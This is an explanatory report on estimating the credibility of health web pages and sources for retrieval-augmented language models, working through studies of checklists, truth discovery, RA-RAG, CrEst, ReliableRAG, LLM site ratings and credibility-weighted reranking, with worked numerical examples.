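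A page's subject predicted errors much better. Of the 15 pages on complementary and alternative medicine, five contained errors, compared with 13 of the other 328. Bernstam and colleagues reported that the odds of an error (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) were 15.6 times as high on the complementary medicine pages. The raw counts give about 12, so the published figure presumably adjusts for something else. Respectful Insolence's *Breast cancer information on the Internet* (2008), a surgeon's blog post about the study, points out that the count covered only errors about breast health and breast cancer, not claims about the alternative therapies themselves, so the true error rate on those pages may well have been higher. Still, filtering out complementary medicine pages would have caught only five of the 18 inaccurate pages.

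Several of the same researchers had already studied herbal remedies, a subject where dangerous advice was common. *Efficacy of Quality Criteria to Identify Potentially Harmful Information* (Walji, Sagaram and colleagues, 2004) examined 150 websites about ginseng, ginkgo and St John's wort. The researchers chose 15 quality criteria that recurred in a 2002 systematic review by Eysenbach and colleagues and that two raters could apply consistently. Reviewers with clinical training compared the sites with agreed lists of facts about each herb. They found statements that could physically harm someone who acted on them, such as advice to exceed the recommended dose, on 38 sites (25%). None of the 15 criteria distinguished these sites from the rest at the significance level the researchers had set.

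### The likelihood ratio of a marker

A correlation doesn't tell a developer how far to trust a page that has a particular marker. Fallis and Frické therefore also calculated likelihood ratios, which doctors use to interpret diagnostic tests. For inaccuracy, a marker's likelihood ratio is

LR(present) = P(marker | inaccurate) / P(marker | accurate)

where P(marker | inaccurate) is the share of inaccurate pages that have the marker. For a page without the marker, the ratio is

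LR(absent) = P(no marker | inaccurate) / P(no marker | accurate)

A ratio of 1 means the marker carries no information. The odds of inaccuracy before looking for the marker, multiplied by the ratio, give the odds afterwards.

Suppose that 5.2% of pages are inaccurate, as in the breast cancer sample, and that 80% of accurate pages and 60% of inaccurate ones list their references (the last two figures are invented). Inaccurate pages are then 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 times as likely as accurate ones to list references, and 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 times as likely to omit them. The odds that a page is inaccurate start at 0.052 / 0.948, or about 0.055. Multiplying them by these ratios gives odds of 0.041 for a page with references, or a chance of about 4%, and 0.110 for a page without them, or about 10%.

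Whether that difference is useful depends on what the developer does with it. In a collection of 10,000 such pages, 520 are inaccurate. Blocking every page without references would be a poor filter because it would remove 1,896 accurate pages along with 208 inaccurate ones, and would miss the 312 inaccurate pages that list references.

The same marker works better when two pages contradict each other. Suppose one page has references, the other doesn't, and exactly one is right. The odds that the page without references is wrong are then 2 / 0.75, or about 2.7 to 1, so choosing the page with references would be right 73% of the time. This figure doesn't depend on how common errors are, but it assumes that the marker is equally informative on questions where pages disagree.

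How common errors are matters when judging a single page, and it varies widely with the question. *The Impact of Inaccurate Internet Health Information* reports that 22 of the 40 Google results for "vaccine danger" and "vaccine safety" were inaccurate, and that the first page for "vaccine danger" contained no accurate sites. The table applies the invented marker to three of these error rates. For the herb sites, the error rate is the share of sites that contain harmful statements.

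| Share of pages with errors | Chance of error with the marker | Chance of error without it | Correlation between marker and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% (breast cancer) | 4% | 10% | −0.11 |
| 25% (herbs) | 20% | 40% | −0.20 |
| 55% (vaccine searches) | 48% | 71% | −0.22 |

In the vaccine searches, a page with the marker would still be wrong almost half the time, so a fixed rule such as "trust pages with references" can't work equally well for every question.

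### Rare errors make correlations small

The last column of the table also casts doubt on the usual interpretation of Bernstam and colleagues' result. At their error rate, the invented marker has a correlation of only −0.11 with errors, even though pages without it are two and a half times as likely to be wrong. That is slightly weaker than the −0.128 they found for the number of criteria met. When 95% of pages are accurate, a modest difference between good and bad pages cannot produce a large correlation.

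The correlation of −0.128, with 5.2% of pages inaccurate, implies that inaccurate pages met fewer criteria on average, by about 0.58 of a standard deviation. If the number of criteria met roughly followed a bell curve, an accurate page would outscore an inaccurate one about two times in three, which is weak but better than chance.

With only 18 inaccurate pages, the estimate is also rough. The 95% interval around the correlation runs from about −0.23 to −0.02, so the total score could have been moderately useful or nearly worthless. The uncertainty was worse for a single criterion, because a study with these numbers would miss a marker as informative as the invented one about half the time. Bernstam and colleagues were right that no criterion reliably identified the inaccurate pages, but their data can't show that the criteria carried no information.

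Taking the pages from the first page of search results probably reduced the correlation further, because the search engines had already removed many of the worst ones. This is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to score a whole index than for one whose system reads only the top results, since that system chooses from much the same narrow range.

The herb study is much harder to explain away, since a quarter of its sites contained harmful statements. The counts that Walji and colleagues published give these likelihood ratios, where a useful sign of quality should come out well below 1:

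| Criterion | Harmful sites that met it | Other sites that met it | Likelihood ratio for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author named | 11 of 38 | 30 of 112 | 1.1 |
| Author's credentials given | 3 of 38 | 14 of 112 | 0.6 |
| References provided | 14 of 38 | 40 of 112 | 1.0 |
| Date of creation or update | 13 of 38 | 36 of 112 | 1.1 |
| Copyright notice | 31 of 38 | 74 of 112 | 1.2 |
| Sources clear | 31 of 38 | 69 of 112 | 1.3 |
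| Editorial review process | 5 of 38 | 4 of 112 | 3.7 |

Only the author's credentials have an encouraging ratio, and it depends on three harmful sites. Clear sources and editorial review were both more common on harmful sites. The researchers tested 44 relationships and warn that these two could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of the protective effect the criteria are supposed to have. A copyright notice was a good sign on fever pages but, if anything, a bad sign here. Walji and colleagues also note that a site's builder can add such a notice without changing the medical content.

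Errors in judging harm could have hidden a modest effect. Two other reviewers, who did not know the hypothesis, checked 30 of the sites. They agreed with each other on harmful statements for 87% of the sites, but their kappa was only 0.26 because such statements were uncommon. However, their joint verdicts agreed well with those of the original reviewers, with a kappa of 0.71. The reviewers judged potential harm rather than accuracy because Walji and colleagues thought there was too little evidence on herbs to test accuracy.

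Walji and colleagues recall that in the same group's earlier work on breast cancer, sites that met more of the JAMA benchmarks were more accurate. They found no such relationship on the herb sites. A developer therefore can't assume that a score that predicts accuracy for one disease will do so for another.

### High scores and complete pages

The best evidence in favour of a checklist is Griffiths and Christensen's (2005) *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers*, an Australian study of 24 websites about depression. Two health professionals counted how many of 20 statements from an Oxford treatment guideline each site correctly endorsed. Two other professionals scored the sites with DISCERN, and so did three people who had experienced depression but had no professional background in mental health. DISCERN scores correlated with the guideline count at 0.80 for the professionals and 0.62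 for the others.

These figures are far higher than anything in the breast cancer study, but the guideline count mostly measures completeness. The average site endorsed 3.6 of the 20 statements. A short page that correctly recommended one treatment would score 1 out of 20, as would a long page that recommended the same treatment along with a dozen useless ones. DISCERN also rewards completeness. The study shows that DISCERN identifies thorough sites well, but it gives much less evidence about whether DISCERN can find false statements.

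The correlation with the guideline count also varied by question. For the professionals, it was 0.88 for the score on relevance and 0.37 for the score on dates. For the consumers, it was 0.68 and 0.18. A program can find a date far more easily than it can judge whether a page answers its readers' questions, so the scoring questions that are easiest to automate may be the least useful.

Other features of the depression sites were also associated with higher guideline counts. Sites with a health professional involved averaged 7.2, compared with 1.4 for the others, and sites with a disclaimer averaged 7.0, compared with 1.2. A disclaimer doesn't itself improve the advice. Griffiths and Christensen suggest that organisations may be more likely both to write good content and to add a disclaimer, but 24 sites were too few to separate the effect of having a disclaimer from that of being run by an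 organisation. Selling or promoting products made no significant difference.

In *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites* (2002), Kunst, Groot and colleagues found weaker relationships across 121 sites on five topics, including ankle sprains and emergency contraception. They recorded whether each site described its sources, gave dates and graded the strength of its evidence. These features had "only slight or at best moderate correlation" with accuracy. One reason is that 93% of the sites described their sources, so that feature did little to distinguish good sites from bad. But Kunst and colleagues again defined accuracy as the share of guideline statements that a site covered.

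A website can be accurate but far from complete. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites*, no website contradicted any item on the accuracy checklist, but accuracy scores varied widely. The average was 14.35, and Wikipedia scored highest at 23. The scores differed because some sites left out more of the checklist than others.

Omissions can hurt people, and Walji and colleagues found that 97% of the herb sites left out something important, such as a drug interaction. A retrieval-augmented model reads several pages and can fill a gap in one from another, but it may copy a false statement straight into its answer. A developer therefore needs to know whether a score detects omissions or false statements.

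A program can also learn to recognise completeness directly. Griffiths, Tang and colleagues, in *Automated Assessment of the Quality of Depression Websites*, compared 110 good pages about depression with about 3,000 others and extracted 29 words and 20 phrases that were typical of the good ones. They made the list long enough to include the name of every treatment with evidence behind it. The program then scored each site as

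S = 17.27 × (0.70 × Q + 0.30 × R)

where Q measures how well the site's pages match those words and phrases, R measures how well they match general vocabulary about depression, and 17.27 puts the result on the same scale as the guideline count. On 30 new sites, the correlation between S and the guideline count was 0.85. This is impressive for a list of words, and it needed no bylines or dates. But a page that calls cognitive therapy a fraud also contains the words "cognitive therapy", so the program would be easy to fool.

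### Transparency and accuracy

The checklists' defenders can reasonably object that these studies test them on something they were never meant to do. *What Is Health Information Quality?* says the HONcode was originally meant to help organisations develop their websites. *Quality and readability of online patient information on treatment for erectile dysfunction* describes certification as evidence of a minimum standard in presenting information ethically and telling readers its source and purpose. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* calls the four JAMA benchmarks indicators of "editorial transparency".

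Promoters of quality checklists have often claimed that they help people find accurate information. The European Commission's *eEurope 2002* (2002) describes rating tools and codes of conduct as meant to help people tell valid and reliable messages from misleading or inaccurate ones. The 1997 article that introduced the JAMA benchmarks has "assuring the quality of medical information" in its title. In *What Do Evaluation Instruments Tell Us About the Quality of Complementary Medicine*, Breckons, Jones and colleagues state the usual assumption that sites meeting the criteria are likely to contain accurate information. Seidman, Steinwachs and Rubin (2003), in *Design and Testing of a Tool for Evaluating the Quality of Diabetes*, complain that most tools measure structural features and other proxies instead of checking accuracy.

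Agreement between checklists doesn't show that their scores predict accuracy, because the checklists share many items. Breckons and colleagues applied 12 checklists to 12 websites about complementary medicine and breast cancer, and ten of the 12 checklists produced broadly similar rankings. But under the HONcode's principles, a company selling herbal medicines to cancer patients tied for fifth with Cancerbackup, a well-known British cancer charity.

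A developer who adds a checklist score to a ranking formula is using it to predict accuracy, whatever the checklist was designed to do. The argument that the checklists measure transparency therefore justifies the checklists themselves, but not this use of them.

Disclosure is valuable because a reader can act on what it reveals. The invented supplement company earned a point on the JAMA benchmarks for disclosing that it makes the vitamin drops it recommends, although a sensible reader would take that as a reason for doubt. The point depends only on whether a disclosure exists. A language model could instead read the disclosure and take the conflict of interest into account.

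A model that considers whether a site sells products would still need evidence about how much weight to give that fact. Walji and colleagues found harmful statements on 14 of the 79 herb sites that sold products (18%) and on 24 of the 71 that did not (34%). Most people would guess that the sites selling products were worse, though the difference did not reach the study's threshold for significance.

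The markers with the best record also mostly depend on someone other than the page's author. A reviewer had to grant the HONcode badge before that scheme closed, and links to a page come from other site owners. The publisher's identity can help too. *Quality of web-based information about the coronavirus disease 2019*, a review of studies from the pandemic's first year, reports fewer inaccuracies from government and health care sources, more from independent users, and mixed results for news outlets. Some markers that authors supply themselves have predicted accuracy, such as the copyright notice on fever pages, but bylines and credentials have repeatedly failed to do so.

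### A fair test for a retrieval system

None of these studies reproduces a retrieval system's task, which is to choose which of a few passages about one question to rely on. A fair test would collect the passages the system retrieves for questions people really ask, including ones where errors are common, and measure how often the credibility score ranks an accurate passage above an inaccurate one for the same question. Most of the studies instead pooled all the topics within their fields, which can make a score look good merely because one topic has both better-presented pages and fewer errors.

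The test needs enough inaccurate passages. By a standard calculation, about 80 accurate and 80 inaccurate ones would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a marker like the invented one. A random sample with errors on 5.2% of pages would need roughly 740 pages for the same chance. Oversampling errors takes less work, but researchers have to correct for it before estimating how often a marked page is wrong in practice. Griffiths and colleagues took a related precaution so that a narrow range of sites wouldn't produce a misleadingly low correlation. They drew equal numbers of depression sites from five bands of Google's PageRank score, which reflects how many pages link to a site and how important those pages are.

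Clinicians would have to judge the passages without seeing the markers. Walji and colleagues removed organisation names, logos and web addresses before their reviewers assessed the content, since a reviewer who sees a hospital's logo may be more forgiving. The clinicians should also record false statements and omissions separately. They should judge the passage the model receives as well as the whole page, because an error elsewhere on the page can't directly affect the model's answer.

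The score also has to improve on what the system can already do. If the search engine already favours sites with many links, a credibility score that mainly reflects links would add very little. A current language model may also recognise a dangerous dose from its training, without using the byline. A useful test would compare the same system with and without the score, on diseases that were not used to develop it. The test should measure the accuracy of the final answers as well as the ranking, because the scores of pages cited in Google's AI Overviews barely correlate with the quality of the answers. Researchers would also need to repeat the test after the score comes into use, since publishers of inaccurate pages can add the markers it relies on.

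## Estimating a source's reliability from agreement and outside ratings

A long record of accuracy is much harder to fake than a byline or a list of references. Several methods therefore estimate how often a source makes true statements and ignore how its pages look. Checking the statements by hand would be slow and expensive, so most of these methods compare sources with one another. Developers can also buy ratings from professional reviewers or ask a language model to rate a site.

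### Truth discovery and Knowledge-Based Trust

Suppose ten websites disagree about the maximum dose of a medicine, and a program has no information about which sites are reliable. Truth discovery is a family of methods for this problem. The program starts by treating every site as equally reliable and takes the most common answer to each question as probably true. It then rates sites that often gave those answers as more reliable and gives their answers more weight in the next round, which may change which answers it favors. The program repeats these steps until its estimates of the answers and of the sites' reliability stabilize.

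In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) estimated the accuracy of web sources, meaning the probability that a fact a source states is correct. Their programs extracted 2.8 billion statements, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), from more than two billion pages. Each source started with a default accuracy of 0.8. After each round of estimation, its new accuracy was the average probability that its statements were true, given what the other sources said.

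The extraction programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, which could make an accurate site seem unreliable. In the paper's illustration, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it, yet five programs of varying quality extract each nationality 12 times. The researchers therefore estimated the reliability of both the programs and the sources, and gave less weight to readings from the less reliable programs.

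The resulting accuracy scores were almost unrelated to Google's link-based PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy scores could therefore help a search engine that already favours well-linked sites.

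Most of the other 15 sites failed the check because their facts were trivial. A site about Hindi films, for example, can make many correct statements just by saying that each of its films is in Hindi. A supplement seller could presumably do the same by listing the correct chemical formulas of its vitamins.

### How much each vote should count

Once a program has estimated the sources' reliability, it can settle a disagreement by a weighted vote. The right weights follow from probability theory if the sources make their errors independently. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and a source is right with probability w. Its answer multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by w / (1 − w). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds, so the weight of its vote is

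v = ln(w / (1 − w))

A source with a reliability of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, so it gets a weight of zero. A reliability of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.41, and 0.9 gives 2.20.

Suppose two sites with a reliability of 0.6 say a medicine is safe for toddlers, and one site with a reliability of 0.9 says it isn't. The two sites' combined weight is 0.81, less than the single site's 2.20, so the single site's answer prevails. The odds in its favour are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so it would be right in 80% of such cases.

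Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong, because two sources are less likely to make the same mistake by chance. In Dong and colleagues' model, which assumes n equally likely wrong answers, a source's weight becomes ln(nw / (1 − w)). If the question is about a dose and has nine plausible wrong answers, the two weaker sites get 2.60 each, so together they now outweigh the stronger one, which gets 4.39. A developer therefore can't use the same weights for a yes-or-no question about safety as for a question about dose.

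### Reliability-Aware RAG

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built truth discovery into a retrieval-augmented model. Their system, Reliability-Aware RAG or RA-RAG, can treat a news site, a social media account or one politician's statements as a source. It estimates each source's reliability before anyone uses it, and nobody has to supply the correct answers:

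1. The developer prepares questions that the sources' documents should answer.
2. For each question, the system retrieves documents from one source at a time, and a language model answers from those documents alone.
3. A checking program replaces any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know". Another program groups answers that have the same meaning.
4. The sources vote on each question, with equal weights in the first round.
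5. A source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out every "I don't know".
6. The source's new weight is v = Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they stop changing.

Without the check in step 3, a model given irrelevant documents may answer from memory, and the source would then get credit for the model's knowledge. On one set of trivia questions, the model answered correctly 26% of the time when the documents were irrelevant, and the check reduced this to 4%.

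When a user asks a question, the system works down the list from the most reliable source, skipping those with nothing relevant. It stops once it has answers from four sources and takes a weighted vote. In a test with 1,000 sources, this cut calls to the language model from 1,000 per question to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance gave 68.9% accuracy.

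The weight Nw − 1 is a simpler substitute for the logarithm, but it can give a different result. With only the three sites from the toddler example, the single site still wins, 1.7 to 1.6. If the system had nine sources and only those three answered, the pair would win 8.8 to 7.1, which is the wrong result for a yes-or-no question. Hwang and colleagues explain that N is the largest possible number of different answers and that a developer can cap it. For yes-or-no medical questions, the cap should be two.

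The researchers tested the system on artificial sources built from public question-answering datasets. In the hardest test, reliable sources were right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%. The table gives answer accuracy with nine sources and Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta.

| Unreliable sources | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Vote with true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
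| 1 of 9 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 of 9 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 of 9 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a system that was given every source's true reliability, even with seven unreliable sources out of nine. This was possible because the researchers chose each unreliable source's false answer at random from nine wrong answers. When two reliable sources both answered, they agreed on the truth about 81% of the time, whereas two unreliable ones gave the same false answer only about 9% of the time.

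Medical misinformation is often less scattered than the errors in this experiment, since many sites repeat the same false claim about a vaccine. If the seven unreliable sources had all repeated one falsehood, it would have won most of the votes in the first round. Step 5 would then have marked the two honest sources as unreliable, and later rounds would have made the error worse. The experiment shows that the method copes well with independent mistakes, which are easier to handle than shared ones.

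Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on two politicians and an X account that shares breaking news. They turned each claim into a question and had GPT-4o-mini answer it from the top 20 Google News results. The estimated reliabilities were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, compared with 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738 from human fact-checkers. These are good estimates, but for the politicians the search may have returned published fact-checks of the same claims. The researchers expect the method to work less well on specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare, and that would include much of medicine.

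### Scoring the retrieved pages, or single claims

RA-RAG needs enough documents from each source to estimate a record. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, avoid this by comparing only the documents retrieved for the current question. Their method uses weak supervision, which estimates the quality of several noisy signals from how well they agree, without correct labels. It turns each document into a vector and assumes that an ideal, true document would lie close to most of them. For three documents i, j and k, the estimated squared distance from document i to the ideal one is

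D_i = ½ (δ_ij + δ_ik − δ_jk)

where δ_ij is the squared distance between documents i and j. The credibility score is 1 / D_i. Suppose δ is 0.2 between pages A and B, and 1.0 between each of them and page C. A and B then have an estimated distance of 0.1 and a score of 10, while C has a distance of 0.9 and a score of about 1.1.

Adding the scores to the prompt raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 43.0% to 50.0% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts. Gemma 7B's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 70.3% on one dataset but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on HotpotQA.

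CrEst may work largely by reducing the influence of off-topic pages rather than by judging credibility. As with relevance scores, opposite claims about the same subject tend to have similar vectors, so the distance between vectors mostly reflects the pages' subjects. However, when Adila and colleagues tested CrEst on pages where they had replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, it outperformed a rival method, though only modestly on two of the three models.

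They acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, and cite research suggesting that this is rare. But it is too common to ignore for health questions, since more than half of the results in the vaccine searches described earlier were inaccurate.

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores single claims instead, since a page can contain both true and false ones. The system breaks each document into short statements, and a language model uses its own knowledge to rate each one from 0 to 10, regardless of how many sources make the same claim. In an example from the model's instructions, the claim that Albert Einstein was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics gets a 0, because Wilhelm Röntgen won it in 1901. The system then combines this rating with relevance and links the best statements into a chain of evidence.

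The researchers tested ReliableRAG on HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, planting one misleading document per question. Ordinary RAG answered 49.9% of the questions exactly right without the planted document and 19.3% with it. ReliableRAG reached 53.4% when given ideal scores (10 for Wikipedia and 1 for the planted document) and 40.3% when given scores from a language model. Discarding the documents that the same model rated poorly gave 38.6%. ReliableRAG's lead over this simpler method was larger on two other datasets, at 4.2 and 6.5 points.

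The gap between 53.4% and 40.3% shows how much depends on the rater. The rater separated planted documents from genuine ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.86, but its AUC for single claims was only 0.67. That score may somewhat understate its performance, because the researchers counted every claim from a planted document as bad, even though some were true. In a simplified version of the system, using a stronger model as the rater raised the share of exact answers from 34.4% to 41.3%, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better still.

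Hwang and colleagues object to judging documents by a model's internal knowledge, because retrieval is meant to supply what the model lacks. Their objection is only partly right. Llama 3 8B could answer just 18.9% of the HotpotQA questions without documents, and recognising a false claim is often easier than recalling the true answer. But the objection is strong for recent information. If a safety agency withdrew a medicine last week, a rater trained last year might score the correct warning low and the outdated advice high.

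### Ratings from experts and from models

Human reviewers can assess a site without relying on majority opinion. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100, as *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) describes. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes similar ratings. Lin and colleagues found that six sets of ratings were highly consistent with one another and combined them into one list of 11,520 sites. A developer can multiply a page's relevance score by a fixed rating of this kind, as *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does.

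The main drawback of the combined list is that it covers few sites. Dong and colleagues' program scored 5.6 million, about 500 times as many. The experts also chose sites for their importance as news sources, so the list leaves out most clinics, patient charities and supplement shops.

Language models can rate far more sites at little cost. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, revised 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility rating between 0 and 1. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts' ratings. Averaging the nine models' ratings would therefore not remove most of the error, since the models probably learned from much of the same text and share many misjudgements.

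Smaller models were more likely than larger ones to guess a rating for an obscure site instead of declining to give one. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. A developer can catch some of these errors by asking the model to identify the organisation before rating the site, then checking its answer against the site's "about" page.

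Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, reported apparently much better agreement. They gave six models the home pages of 2,286 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. Depending on the model, they agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considered unreliable. But the models also marked up to 35% of reliable outlets as unreliable. They matched Media Bias/Fact Check well on outlets with high or low credibility, but two models called about three-quarters of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable.

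The two studies are compatible, because sorting clear cases into two groups is easier than ranking thousands of sites. A model's rating may be good enough to flag the worst sites for a person to review, but it is a poor basis for blocking sites automatically or choosing between two respectable ones.

Both studies found a political skew. Yang and Menczer found that every model favoured liberal outlets by default, and that telling a model it was a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings towards that party's side. Loru and colleagues found that models wrongly marked reliable outlets as unreliable more often when they were right-leaning than when they were centrist or left-leaning. They suggest that the models learned to associate right-leaning language with misinformation because the two often appeared together in the training data. The models also linked the term "vaccines" with unreliable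 outlets. This is worrying for a health system because public health agencies often write about vaccines.

The models seem to rely heavily on reputation. In Loru and colleagues' study, Gemini had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.78 from the web address alone and 0.86 with the home page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between one model's built-in trust in news brands and Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but with only eight brands the 95% interval is 0.26 to 1.00. Reputation is useful for judging a famous newspaper but provides almost no evidence about a clinic's new blog.

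### Copies, minorities, new sites and changes of subject

Weighted voting assumes that sources are independent, but websites often copy one another. Suppose a site with a reliability of 0.6 publishes a false claim and five others reprint it. If the program gives all six a reliability of 0.6, their combined weight on a yes-or-no question is 2.43, enough to outvote a site with a reliability of 0.9. They should count as one source, with a weight of 0.41. The copies also agree with one another, which raises their estimated reliability in later rounds. Dong and colleagues knew of methods for detecting copies but couldn't apply them to billions of pages. Detecting copies is much easier for a system that compares only the few pages it has retrieved, though it may still miss paraphrases. Letting the language model choose doesn't avoid the problem, since repetition can influence the model too.

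Even when sources don't copy each other, a correct minority can be outvoted. A voting system that gave the major health agencies a high weight would probably have rejected early warnings that COVID-19 was airborne, and rated the scientists who gave those warnings as less reliable than before.

One remedy is to start from facts that experts have settled. Dong and colleagues set the initial accuracy of sources using Freebase, a large database of facts, instead of a default value. This raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.44 to 0.69. That area measures how well the program separated true statements from false ones, and a perfect score is 1. They also used Freebase to evaluate the results, so some of that gain may be circular. A health developer could similarly estimate reliability on questions that clinical guidelines answer. This would keep a majority of sources that are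 wrong from setting the weights, but it wouldn't help on a question where the guidelines are wrong.

New and small sites have too short a record to judge. Dong and colleagues' program could reliably extract five or more statements from only about 6% of pages. Even five is very few, since a site that is wrong one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of getting all five right. Records can also go out of date. RA-RAG needs periodic updates, and Hwang and colleagues warn that a hacker could take over a trusted account and spread falsehoods before the next update.

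A single score can also hide large differences between subjects. A fitness site might have made 900 statements about running shoes, 95% of them correct, and 100 about supplements, 30% correct. Its overall reliability would be 88.5%, giving its vote a weight of 2.04 on a yes-or-no question. On supplements, the weight should be −0.85, so its claims should count as evidence for the opposite. Estimating reliability by subject would fix this, but each estimate would rest on fewer statements. Dong and colleagues faced the same trade-off. They first scored each kind of fact on each page separately, and one version of their program merged groups with fewer than five statements into larger ones. A site with only three claims about supplements could therefore still be judged on its knowledge of shoes.

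## Using credibility scores when ranking and reading sources

A developer can use credibility scores, even rough ones, without retraining the language model. The scores can change which pages reach the prompt or how much each page in it influences the model's answers. In both cases, errors in the scores carry over into those answers.

### Multiplying relevance by a reliability prior

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes about the simplest method. Each document gets a reliability prior, a number that depends only on its type of source, and the system ranks documents by

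score(x, d) = s(x, d) × λ(d)

where s(x, d) is the similarity between the question and the document, and λ(d) is the prior. The researchers set the priors by hand. They gave 0.95 to peer-reviewed work, 0.90 to government pages, 0.75 to established news, 0.70 to organisations' reports, 0.50 to blogs, 0.40 to users' posts, 0.35 to unknown sources and 0.30 to AI-generated text. To fill five places in the prompt, the system first fetches 15 candidates by similarity alone, since reordering only the top five would leave the same five.

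The three invented pages about a toddler's fever show how much depends on the prior. One developer might set it at 0.9 for public bodies, 0.6 for commercial publishers and 0.3 for companies that sell a remedy. Another might use each page's JAMA score divided by four.

| Page | Similarity | Prior from source type | Score | Prior from JAMA | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: public health service | 0.74 | 0.9 | **0.67** | 0.5 | 0.37 |
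| B: commercial publisher | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| C: supplement seller | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.0 | **0.82** |

Ranking by similarity alone would put the seller's inaccurate page first. The priors based on source type move the public health service to the top, while the JAMA priors keep the seller first and greatly widen its lead over the health service.

Multiplying also gives the prior a great deal of power. Pages on the same topic tend to have similar relevance scores, but these priors differ threefold. A government page about infant sleep, with a similarity of only 0.30, would score 0.27 and outrank the seller's page about fevers. It would first have to get into the pool of candidates, which offers some protection. Ge, Wu and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, instead add the two scores:

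score = relevance + β × credibility

A developer can use β to control how much relevance to give up for credibility. With the source-type priors from the table, the seller stays first if β is below about 0.07, the commercial publisher leads between about 0.07 and 0.2, and the health service leads above 0.2. The right value isn't obvious, so a developer would have to tune it on questions with known answers.

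The test of the multiplied version was small, with ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which were written to mislead. Reranking raised the average number of relevant documents in the top five from 2.4 to 3.6. This is strange because the researchers defined relevance by topic, and the prior contains no information about topic. Presumably the relevant documents tended to come from source types with high priors, which may not be true of another collection.

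Reranking did much less to keep out the misleading documents, whose average number in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4. The number fell for four of the questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. It can rise because the prior also lowers the rank of harmless documents from weak sources. A misleading forum post with a prior of 0.40 can overtake an accurate page of unknown origin, which gets 0.35.

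Even this modest result relied on the generous assumption that the system would have the correct source type for every document. All ten misleading documents were labeled "user-generated" or "AI-generated", but a supplement company that publishes AI-written articles under a doctor's name will not label them as AI-generated. When the researchers gave misleading documents the labels of more reliable sources, the system was less able to suppress them.

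The researchers also tried smoothing, which adjusts a document's prior according to the documents most similar to it:

λ′(d) = λ(d) + 0.10 × Σ s(d, n) × λ(n)

The sum runs over the three nearest neighbours, n, and the system caps the result at 1. The idea is that a page close to reliable pages is probably reliable too. But every term in the sum is positive, so smoothing can only raise a prior. If the three fever pages were the whole collection, each with a similarity of 0.8 to the others, the seller's prior would rise from 0.30 to 0.42 and the health service's from 0.90 to 0.97. The seller's page has the lowest prior of the three, and it gains the most because its neighbours have the highest priors. A page that copies official advice and changes one dose would benefit in the same way. In the experiment, smoothing made little difference.

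### Health questions at TREC

Larger tests took place at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has research teams run their search systems on the same documents and questions. In the early 2020s, TREC's Health Misinformation Track used questions about whether a treatment helps with a condition. Assessors judged retrieved documents on usefulness, credibility and whether their answers matched the medical evidence.

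The organisers used these judgements to build one ideal ranking of helpful documents and another of harmful ones. A measure called compatibility compares a system's results with each ranking and gives most weight to the top places. The system's overall score is its compatibility with the helpful ranking minus its compatibility with the harmful one. This suits retrieval-augmented models much better than counting relevant pages, because a relevant page with a dangerous answer lowers the score.

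*Vera* (Pradeep et al., 2021) describes one of the best-known entries. Pradeep and colleagues found that rankers trained only for relevance can promote harmful misinformation, so they added a language model trained to separate helpful documents from harmful ones. Their system came first in the 2020 track, and its best run led the next best by 19.2 points on the main measure.

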